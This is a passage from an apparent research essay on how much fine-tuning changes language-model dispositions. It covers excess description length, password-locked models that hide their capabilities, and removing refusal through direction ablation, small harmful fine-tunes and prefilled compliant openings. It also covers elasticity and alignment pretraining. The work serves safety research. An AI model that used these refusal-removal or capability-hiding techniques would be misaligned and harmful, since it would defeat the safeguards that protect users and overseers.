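$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

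If a model is learning 100 facts worth 5 bits each, the EDL after ten examples is only about 2.3 bits, or 0.23 bits per example, because the model still fails on most new questions. The ratio peaks at 1.5 bits per example after 179 examples, when the EDL is 267 bits. This is well before the model has seen all 100 facts, which takes 519 examples on average. After 1,000 examples, the EDL is close to its maximum of 500 bits, but the ratio has fallen to 0.5 bits per example because most of the later examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

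Learning a format can obscure this pattern. Suppose every training answer begins with the same unusual phrase, which takes 20 bits to send the first time and almost none afterwards. If the word that depends on the model's goal takes one bit in each of ten examples, Alice sends about 30 bits, two thirds of them for the phrase. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the answer that matters, or teaching the format beforehand. To measure a goal, researchers would have to count only the words that a model with that goal would choose differently from a model without it. Those words may be hard to identify, because a goal can also affect what a model leaves out.

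### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation draws out something the model already has, while teaching adds something it lacked. Donoway and colleagues predict that in elicitation, the total EDL should be small relative to the improvement, and the EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because the first examples show the model what to do and the rest mostly repeat it. They expect the total to be large in teaching, where the EDL per example may rise at first, as it does with the 100 facts.

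The second prediction needs a qualification, which the 1,024 characters bring out. Suppose the test asks the ten questions equally often. After training on $n$ of them, the model still has to pay one bit for each of the others, so

$$\text{EDL} = n - n \cdot \frac{10-n}{10} = \frac{n^2}{10}.$$

That is 0.1 bits per example after one question, 0.5 after five and 1 after ten. The curve rises as if the model were being taught, even though it could already write as any of the characters. In this calculation, choosing among 1,024 characters is the same as learning ten one-bit facts. The curve would fall from the beginning if the first example carried most of the necessary bits, as a long demonstration might. A fair comparison between tasks therefore needs examples that carry similar amounts of information.

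Experiments support the distinction overall. In a preview of their measurements, Donoway and colleagues report the predicted curves for arithmetic and reasoning tasks in several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and in TinyStories-1B. When they shuffled the answers at random, the EDL fell to nearly zero. Their most informative experiment changed what a model knew while keeping the task the same. They first taught it multiplication written with the usual operator, then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

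The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of what a model can do. This fits the finding in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap.

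An adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL per trainable parameter passes a threshold, which Donoway and colleagues put at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with three million parameters, that means 30,000 to 300,000 bits for elicitation and more than three million for teaching. If the threshold simply measured storage space, it should be the same for both. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open, so it would be premature to use the threshold to test whether a disposition was already present.

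### Models that hide what they can do

In most fine-tuning experiments, researchers don't know which capabilities the model already had. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding capabilities. They trained a model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming problems, for instance, a seven-billion-parameter model imitated a one-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned the locked model on good answers to prompts without the password.

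On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because whole responses are more informative and harder to memorize. A choice among four options provides at most two bits on average, while a page of code can provide hundreds.

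One demonstration is far too few to have taught the model to program again. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B, though less accurate than they were with the password, so some of their ability must have come from somewhere other than the answers. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, including some behind different passwords. This suggests that the examples changed a general tendency to perform badly, which would take much less information than restoring each skill.

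But the low cost may also partly reflect a weak lock, since the lock was itself added by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues found broadly similar results in models that had the lock from the beginning of their training, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. Some ways of hiding a capability are also harder to undo than others. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a new kind of model with a hidden capability, and for writing code only fine-tuning brought it out, which shows that a capability can be present even when prompts can't reveal it.

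### What a few bits show about a goal

The password experiments involve capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to a change of goal. If a few bits are enough to change the goal, the model must already have given the new disposition a reasonable probability. The examples selected that disposition and supplied very little of its content.

We can't infer from selection alone why the probability was high. Pre-training, an earlier round of fine-tuning or a weakly anchored old disposition could each explain it. The new goal's simplicity could also explain it, but we would need separate evidence that this model gives simple goals a higher probability.

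The bits also don't identify a goal more precisely than the data do. Adding an eleventh question to the ten above, such as whether to deceive one's developers when they can't find out, raises the number of possible characters to 2,048. The original ten answers fit two of them, an honest one and one that only pretends to be honest. If the test contains only the original questions, a model with either character can have a test loss of zero and an EDL of ten bits. Telling the two apart takes one more bit, which the EDL includes only if the test contains the eleventh question.

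Even if the test includes such situations, they may be too rare to affect the result much. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule's contribution to average performance is proportional to how often the rule applies. If such situations make up one in 1,000 test examples, and knowing the right response saves five bits on each, the average improvement is 0.005 bits per example. This kind of measure would therefore barely reflect what a scheming model would do on the rare occasions when it could misbehave without being caught, unless researchers deliberately included more of those occasions in the test.

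EDL also applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning would need further theory. This gap is significant for research on goals because many worries about unintended goals concern models that learn from rewards.

### Learning rate, data order and steps

The number of bits measured for the same change depends on how the model is trained. In the five-example run above, a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, might mean that the examples take 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 bits to send. Alice would then send 25 bits instead of 14. If further passes brought the model to the same test loss of 0.8 bits, the EDL would be 21 bits instead of 10, although the model had learned to predict new answers equally well. A very high learning rate can also raise the EDL, by making the early predictions worse, and changing the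 optimizer can affect it too. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a real property of learning, because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. But the best settings for one goal may be poor for another, so fixed settings can favour one of them.

The order of the examples matters too. For an ideal learner, a given set of answers takes the same total number of bits in any order, but this isn't guaranteed for a network trained by small adjustments. Random shuffling leaves the expected total unchanged, but single runs still vary. If each of 1,000 examples varied independently by about 2 bits, the total would vary by about 63 bits, more than the 50-bit advantage that Carlsmith considers. Averaging 100 runs with fresh examples would reduce this to about 6 bits. A deliberate order can matter more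 than chance. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) describes a learner that can't use any instruction about its target until it has learned a certain prerequisite. Any examples of the target shown before then would be wasted, and counting them would overstate how many the target requires.

Steps, the number of times that training updates the parameters, are a weaker unit than examples or bits because they depend on how many examples go into each update. Suppose the untrained model in the five-example run gives each of the five answers a probability of 1/64. If all five examples go into a single update, Alice has to send every answer using the untrained model's probabilities, which takes 6 bits per answer, or 30 bits in total. The first pass then takes one step instead of five but uses more than twice as many bits.

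The number of steps also depends on the learning rate, because smaller updates usually mean more of them, and on the number of passes through the data. Greenblatt and colleagues got the best results by going over their few demonstrations many times. Fifty passes over one demonstration take fifty steps, but Alice would send that demonstration only once. A model can also spend a million steps memorizing coin tosses without learning anything that generalizes. The number of steps doesn't limit the length of a description either, since nobody could rebuild a model from that number without the data. Step counts can still show which of two models changes faster if both are trained with the same data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size.

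## Removing the habit of refusal

Refusing harmful requests is the most studied example of a trained disposition that is easy to remove. A small fine-tune can largely remove it from a chat model, and so can suppressing a single direction in the model's activations. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests before one such fine-tune and to 87.9% after a few training steps. If ease of removal meant that a disposition was simple, refusal would have to be very simple.

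### One direction in the activations

At each stage of its computation, a language model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present in the activations to a greater or lesser degree. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that they described as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

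"Necessary" here means that suppressing the direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. "Sufficient" means that adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests as well. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous.

These claims describe how particular models responded to particular requests, and they hold less strictly than the same words would in logic. Llama 2 models with the direction removed but their standard instructions kept gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of the requests in one test, compared with 78% to 84% for the Qwen models. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that suppressing the direction still left a 20% refusal rate for harmful requests, down from 68%.

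### A switch downstream of a judgement

In a smoke alarm, a wire runs from the detector to the siren. Cutting the wire keeps the siren silent however much smoke there is, and putting a current through it makes the siren sound in clean air. The wire is necessary and sufficient for the noise, but someone who studied only the wire would learn nothing about how to detect smoke.

The same can be true of a refusal direction. Suppose a model computes a number $f(x)$ for how harmful a request $x$ appears, and refuses whenever

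$$f(x) > t$$

for some positive threshold $t$. If this number reaches the rest of the network along only one direction, suppressing that direction sets it to zero for every request, and the model stops refusing. The change is the same whether $f$ looks for ten forbidden words or weighs up what the user probably intends. Its length therefore doesn't depend on $K(f)$, the complexity of the judgement. Like disconnecting the toy model's goal slot, this is a removal and not a replacement.

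Real chat models seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, both at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the reply. At the end of the request, the activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. At the end of the formatting, they clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse.

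Each point gave a direction. In Llama 2, the average similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. To test what each direction does, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the activations towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them towards refusal generally left it at "No".

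The two directions therefore have different effects, but this test can't fully show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because a model would also say "No" if the push simply made it more negative. Another of their experiments, which removed refusal by fine-tuning, gives better evidence. The models then accepted harmful requests, but their activations at the end of the request still represented those requests as harmful almost as strongly as before.

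That knowledge isn't perfect. Zhao and colleagues also used the activations to classify harmful requests that the original models had wrongly accepted. The method classified 94% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Many of the mistakes in Llama 3 and Qwen2 may therefore have come from a failure to recognize harm rather than a fault in the switch.

Other models show a similar separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the signal for harm is clearest in the middle layers. The change that accompanies refusal grows towards the late layers and is nearly at right angles to the harm signal. The model detects harm in all the languages tested, somewhat better in English, but its refusals vary much more between languages. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an experiment in which progressively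 more of an OLMo model's moral content was transplanted from one input to another. The model's moral judgements kept changing as more was transplanted, but the effect on refusal levelled off after the single dimension that represents harm. Refusal apparently depends on only a small part of what that model represents about right and wrong.

### Several directions and eleven kinds of refusal

Later work has revised the claim that only one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. Each cone has up to five directions at right angles to each other, and mixtures of them also control refusal, though some mixtures work poorly, especially in smaller models.

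Two directions at right angles can still influence each other, because later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one often weakened the other in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if suppressing either one leaves the other equally strong in every layer. They found several directions that nearly passed, and in a small Gemma model, suppressing four of them together removed refusal more effectively than suppressing Arditi and colleagues' direction. Because directions at right angles can interact, the right angle between harm and refusal is weak evidence by itself that the two are independent, and interventions like Zhao and colleagues' are more informative.

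Controlling refusal through five directions instead of one involves more numbers, but still a tiny share of the model. In the Qwen2.5 family, each direction has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits per number, five directions in the larger model take 409,600 bits, about one part in 550,000 of the whole network. A single direction takes 81,920 bits, over 1,600 times as many as Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer. These are loose upper bounds, since coarser numbers would probably work too, but a "one-dimensional" change does not necessarily have a short description.

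Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, while others were responses to questions that left out necessary information, asked for something a language model can't do, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2, the similarity between the directions for two kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

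Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that the model isn't human, while the one for incomplete questions led to short replies expressing confusion.

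Some of this agreement could be a ceiling effect. Joad and colleagues compare all 11 directions at strengths where most of the directions made the models refuse more than 90% of all requests, which leaves little room for differences. At lower strengths, the directions still followed broadly the same pattern, though some of those unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

To explain the common effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They studied only Gemma and Llama this way, since no suitable autoencoder existed for their Qwen model. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, including features for harmful requests and prohibited content. A larger set of features appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as those for legal disclaimers in refusals to give professional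 advice. Adding a combination of only ten refusal features raised refusal rates.

Suppressing the directions produced less uniform results. On a common set of requests that the models had refused, suppressing a direction derived from one kind of refusal turned fewer than a quarter of the refusals into answers in 27 of 33 combinations of model and direction. Suppressing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% of them into answers, depending on the model, which supports the idea of a shared core. However, Joad and colleagues also write that suppressing a direction derived from safety refusals sharply reduced refusals of that kind. This is hard to reconcile with the common set, where suppressing the same direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, unless the set consisted mostly of other kinds.

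The differences between kinds of refusal may partly reflect how developers train models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that models learn to decline harmful requests and to admit ignorance at different stages and from different data. That alone could give the two kinds different directions.

### The first few tokens of a reply

Refusal is also narrow in that it is concentrated at the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues compared a chat model with its base model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, measuring how far the two models' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

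Starting a reply with a refusal prevents most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to 2.1% when its reply already began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text how a refusal usually continues, so safety training can reduce harmful answers by making the model more likely to start a refusal.

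If a base model starts one reply in 1,000 with a refusal, then a refusal at the start of a training example carries about ten bits of information, and the rest of the example may add few more.

Qi and colleagues also explain why training might stop at this point. People who write example replies don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for what follows one. Little therefore stops a reply once it has begun to comply. The fine-tuning that removed refusal from Llama 2 also changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

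As a harmful reply gets longer, a model's information about harm lasts much longer than its tendency to refuse. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of a range of open models. The classifiers recognized harmful replies almost every time, even after 2,500 tokens, when the models' own refusals had almost disappeared. The models could also use this information, which the classifiers' success alone doesn't show. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker for a new reply partway through a harmful one, most of the models with good safety training refused more than 95% of the time.

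### Deeper refusal for the same training cost

A different training method can make refusal extend further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared two ways of training models on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Both teach the model to prefer the safe reply and measure its progress against a reference copy. Standard preference training shuffles the pairs and keeps the same reference throughout. The staged method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, divides them into three stages, and replaces the reference with the newly trained model after each stage. A pair counts as easy if the model's answer before training is closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one.

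The experiment used three models with eight or nine billion parameters, whose refusal had already been removed. After training, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each method had lowered the log probability of the tokens in 200 unsafe replies. The total reduction was about three times as large with staged training as with standard training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction per token was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, standard training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and staged training made it about 8,100 times less likely. Standard training therefore also had some effect well beyond the opening.

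The deeper suppression coincided with better behaviour. On three sets of requests unlike those in training, the average rate of harmful answers was 23.5% with standard training and 9.9% with staged training. Staged training also made the models more resistant to attacks that start the model's reply with compliant text.

The two methods used the same data, adapters of the same size and the same number of steps, except in one model, where staged training took fewer steps. Deep refusal therefore required no more examples, parameters or steps to install than shallower refusal. The amount of fine-tuning needed to install a disposition doesn't reveal how deep it goes, even when its intended content is the same. It remains open whether deep refusal takes more fine-tuning to remove, because all five attacks in the study worked through the input or the opening of the reply.

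### How simple refusal might be

There is a good case that refusal is simple, although the small amount of fine-tuning needed to remove it is only weak evidence of that. For someone who already understands harm, "decline if the request is harmful" is a short rule, and base models seem to have most of what it requires. Qi and colleagues found that base models can continue a refusal. According to research by Kissane and others, cited by Joad and colleagues, they also refuse quite often before any chat training.

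Base models represent harm as well. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect it in the activations of five base models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. Given one harmful and one harmless request, a classifier would rate the harmful one higher 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. None of these models uses the transformer architecture, which most language models use. In another experiment, a single rotation carried the refusal signal from a transformer's activation space into a non-transformer model's, where it still controlled refusal. This would be surprising if refusal were intricate and specific to each network.

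Installing refusal can also take little fine-tuning, which is more direct evidence of its complexity than how easily it can be removed. The 13 refusals in Zhou and colleagues' training data were enough for their model to respond safely to most sensitive prompts, and in the OLMo result, refusal depended on a single dimension of harm. Together, these findings make it likely that basic refusal has low conditional complexity, given a pre-trained model. More reliable refusal may take a longer description, since Zhou and colleagues' model did worse on openly malicious prompts.

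The case that refusal is simple is much weaker without a pre-trained model. Someone starting from nothing would have to describe harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harm vary between categories of risk, while those for refusal are much more alike, as one would expect if most of the complexity lay in judging what is harmful. The 130-million-parameter model shows that a fairly small network can separate harmful from harmless requests in one test. But at 16 bits per parameter, it takes up about two billion bits, so its size gives only a very loose upper bound on the complexity of that judgement. Recognising that a request to "kill the lights" is harmless also takes a good deal of knowledge about language.

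Refusal may also be unusually easy to control with a single direction because many developers trained models either to comply or to refuse. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 this way but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that focuses on whether the output is safe. A model that has to decide how much it can safely answer may not have a single direction that controls that decision.

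A model that refuses to help with a burglary does not necessarily have the goal of preventing burglaries. A model with that goal might warn the intended victim if it could, or notice when a series of innocent-looking questions added up to a plan. Most experiments on refusal measure only whether a reply declines a request.

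## How training history changes the cost

Kumar and colleagues used the same data to give two sets of models the same preference for safe replies, but one set's refusals reached much further into a reply. Comparisons like this can separate complexity from shallowness. Researchers train the same disposition into copies of a model in different ways, then measure how much further training each copy needs before the disposition changes. If the amount varies between copies, it depends on more than the disposition's content.

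The test needs a graded measure of cost. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure that fine-tunes a model on GSM8K mathematics problems after replacing a chosen fraction of them with unsafe questions and answers, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The cost could then be the smallest fraction that makes a model comply with harmful requests. If two models refused equally often before fine-tuning, but one starts complying at 1% and the other at 10%, their histories account for the tenfold difference.

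Copies that behave the same on one set of requests can still differ in content, so they have to match in varied situations. A difference in cost refutes the claim that cost depends only on how complex the disposition is in itself. Cost could still measure conditional complexity, because the copies are different models and the same new goal can have a shorter description given one than given the other.

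### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that fine-tuning undoes alignment so easily because models are aligned on far less data than they are pre-trained on. Ji and colleagues use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency, when trained further, to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training.

Their theory treats a model as a compressor of text. All possible texts form a branching tree, and a model of limited size can represent the tree only down to some depth. Let $M$ be the number of texts in the tree cut off at that depth, and $\gamma^{D_i}$ the number of bits that the model needs on average for a text from dataset $D_i$. The normalized compression rate is

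$$\gamma^{D_i/D} = \log M - \gamma^{D_i}.$$

If all the texts were equally likely, each would take $\log M$ bits, so the normalized rate is the number of bits the model saves. By this formula a higher rate means better compression, although Ji and colleagues describe a lower rate as better.

The theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, such as the pre-training data, a small one $D_2$, such as the alignment data, and a much smaller perturbation $D_3$. If $D_1$ is $k$ times as large as $D_2$, then adding a little of $D_3$ changes the normalized rate for $D_2$ about $k$ times as much as it changes the rate for $D_1$. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring, which corresponds to $D_1$, stretches less.

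The inverse relation with size has a simple explanation. A model that fits both datasets as well as possible has already made their total code length as short as it can. Near a minimum, a small nudge hardly changes the total, so if $\Delta L_1$ and $\Delta L_2$ are the changes in the average code length for each dataset,

$$|D_1|\,\Delta L_1 + |D_2|\,\Delta L_2 \approx 0.$$

If the pre-training set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, a change of 0.001 bits per text in the pre-training set accompanies a change of one bit per text in the alignment set.

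However, the equation requires the two changes to have opposite signs, whereas in Ji and colleagues' theorem both rates change in the same direction. Their proof drops a term that is as large as the one it keeps. If that term is restored and their other assumptions are kept, a small unrelated perturbation slightly shortens the code for the small dataset and lengthens the code for the large one. The theorem is right about the relative size of the two changes, but it doesn't show that further training damages alignment more than it damages pre-training.

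The theorem also leaves out training history. Its model learns from all three datasets at once, whereas a real chat model sees its alignment data last and may fit that data much better than a jointly trained model would.

Ji and colleagues also assume that, in every dataset, the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, so that a few texts are very likely and most are rare. They call this assumption the theory's main limitation. A broad sample of the internet and a few thousand polite refusals probably have different parameters.

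### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues use "resistance" for a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and they tested for it in experiments that don't depend on the theorem. They fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each one after a third, two thirds and all of the data. They collected answers from each saved version, then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training back towards the pre-trained model gave a lower training loss than training away from it in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. The two losses were 0.1666 and 0.2346 in one comparison, but almost equal in another, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

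The 27 out of 27 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two directions use different answers as training data. If earlier versions write more predictable text, training on it produces a lower loss even when no force pulls the model back. Excess description length would correct for this, but raw training loss doesn't.

The rebound experiments come closer to the fixed-content test because the intended disposition stayed the same and only the amount of training differed. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B to write positive film reviews or to answer safely, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned them on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. The models trained on more of the initial examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. On this evidence, ten times as much training in a disposition made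 it easier to remove.

Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and found that more pre-training led to a faster initial decline. Larger Qwen models also declined faster than smaller ones. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a stronger pull towards pre-training. But Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger and longer-trained models need fewer adjustable numbers to learn a new task, so these models may instead be learning the opposite behaviour faster.

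Ji and colleagues found the same effect when they used preference training for the second stage, and when they trained the negative behaviour before the positive one. If the pre-trained model lies somewhere between the two extremes, a pull towards it is consistent with the results in both orders. But the second dataset also moves the model in that direction each time, so harmless data that favours neither behaviour would be a better test.

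In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on different sets of 3,000 examples, chosen from 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. One set contained the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the model's parameters most, and another contained examples with moderate gradients.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After middling-gradient examples | After high-gradient examples |
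|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 15.1% |

The high-gradient examples also left the models' predictions closer to those of the pre-trained versions, as elasticity predicts, and Bach and colleagues call their evidence consistent with it. In the final layer, high-gradient examples tended to push the parameters back towards their pre-trained values, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.41, and the middle layers showed no such tendency. Many of these examples had very short answers, whereas chat models usually write at length, so some of the movement towards pre-training may be a change of format. The number of examples is an unreliable measure of fine-tuning cost here, because the high-gradient set raised the rate of harmful answers four to seven times as much as an equally large set of examples with mid-range gradients.

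### Narrowness instead of size

A rival account explains rebound by how varied a model's replies are. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how one small training step changes the probability $a$ that a model gives an aligned reply. The training data exert a driving force, which depends on whether they resemble the model's aligned or non-aligned replies. The model's existing distribution of replies adds a rebound force. In the simplest case, where training on one reply doesn't affect the others, the rebound force is

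$$-a\sum_i (p_i^{+})^2 + (1-a)\sum_j (p_j^{-})^2,$$

where $p_i^{+}$ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens when the reply turns out aligned, and $p_j^{-}$ the same probabilities when it doesn't. A sum of squares is 1 if all the probability falls on one token, and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten.

Suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and their other replies start in ten equally likely ways. The first model always opens a refusal with the same word, so its rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. The second has ten equally likely openings for refusals, so its force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$, about eleven times weaker. Although both models refuse equally often, the second is much easier to push away from refusing. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the training data in safety experiments, and the results were consistent with this prediction.

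The force also grows with $a$, which fits Ji and colleagues' finding that the better-trained models fell faster. But the full formula multiplies both forces by $a(1-a)$, which shrinks as $a$ approaches 1, so an almost perfectly consistent disposition should change slowly at first. The derivation assumes small steps and a roughly stable pattern of influence between examples, so it may not hold for long fine-tuning runs.

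Huang and colleagues also predicted and found that a model relearns a disposition faster than it first learned it, even after other training has weakened the visible behaviour. They saw this with safety, film-review sentiment and the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning. A tendency to return to pre-trained behaviour would not by itself make the second round faster, so some trace of the first round must remain, much as the toy model's disconnected goal slot still held its old number.

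The same kind of trace may explain why misaligned chat models are easy to repair. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned chat models using one combination of topic and task at a time, such as bad medical advice, and then fine-tuned them on good answers. Good answers from almost any of 12 combinations brought broad misalignment close to zero. These models had been through ordinary alignment training before they were misaligned, so repairing them may take much less fine-tuning than aligning a model for the first time.

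### Values in pre-training

If a disposition is shallow because it is learned late and from little data, adding the relevant data to pre-training should make the disposition harder to remove. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems has lasting effects in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. On questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, the unmodified model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions for which no documents had been written, the rates were 40% and 6%.

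Both models then went through the same post-training, about four billion tokens of ordinary assistant training, which did not erase the difference between them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the misaligned option 34% and 9% of the time. A model trained with added documents about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned option most often before post-training, at 51%, but less often than the unmodified model afterwards. Pre-training on a bad disposition may make that disposition easier for later training to target.

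To test for elasticity, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. None drifted back to its pre-training level. This counts against elasticity as a general law, at least for harmless fine-tuning of models this small. But the models without the added documents kept their scores too, so the test doesn't show that values learned in pre-training are more durable than values learned later.

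The advantage disappeared in a harsher test, adapter fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All the models became broadly misaligned, and no version of pre-training gave consistent protection. The good documents didn't have to come early in pre-training. Adding about 500 million tokens of them near the end gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for ten times as many spread over the whole run. All these results come from choices between two written options, which is a limited measure of a disposition and doesn't establish that a model has a goal.

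Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety material consisted of harmful passages rewritten to explain the risks and dialogues in which an assistant refuses. In some versions, they also tagged harmful text. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% of pre-training, after 60%, or not at all. All the models then received the same post-training, which included refusals, and one pass over GSM8K.

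Timing made the clearest difference after the mathematics training. With ordinary text generation, the model that started on safety material after 20% of pre-training kept its safety best. With a method that uses the tags to discard risky continuations, starting at the beginning worked best. Earlier starts also meant more safety material, but Sam and colleagues point out that more material didn't consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing matters in its own right. They don't know why, but suggest that a model may integrate safety more deeply once it has stable concepts to attach it to.

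*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came close to running the fixed-content test in a small artificial world. The world contains drugs and their effects, and the only harmful request is to name a drug that causes a given injury. All the models had 135 million parameters and learned to refuse such requests when asked directly. Li, Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless data and measured how often they answered harmful requests.

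| Pre-training data | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Statements naming a drug for a given injury rewritten as warnings | 62.0% |
| The same statements removed | 43.2% |
| All mentions of injuries removed | Close to 0% |
| The same statements removed, with a safety verdict after each short passage | 2.2% |

Refusals that worked equally well against direct requests therefore took very different amounts of fine-tuning to remove. Removing all mentions of injuries works because the model then lacks the answers, so an attacker would have to teach them. It also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. The verdicts preserved accuracy, but the model now produces verdicts on its own text as it writes and stops when one is "unsafe", which is arguably a different disposition from plain refusal. The same method also reduced the success of harmless and harmful fine-tuning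 attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary educational text.

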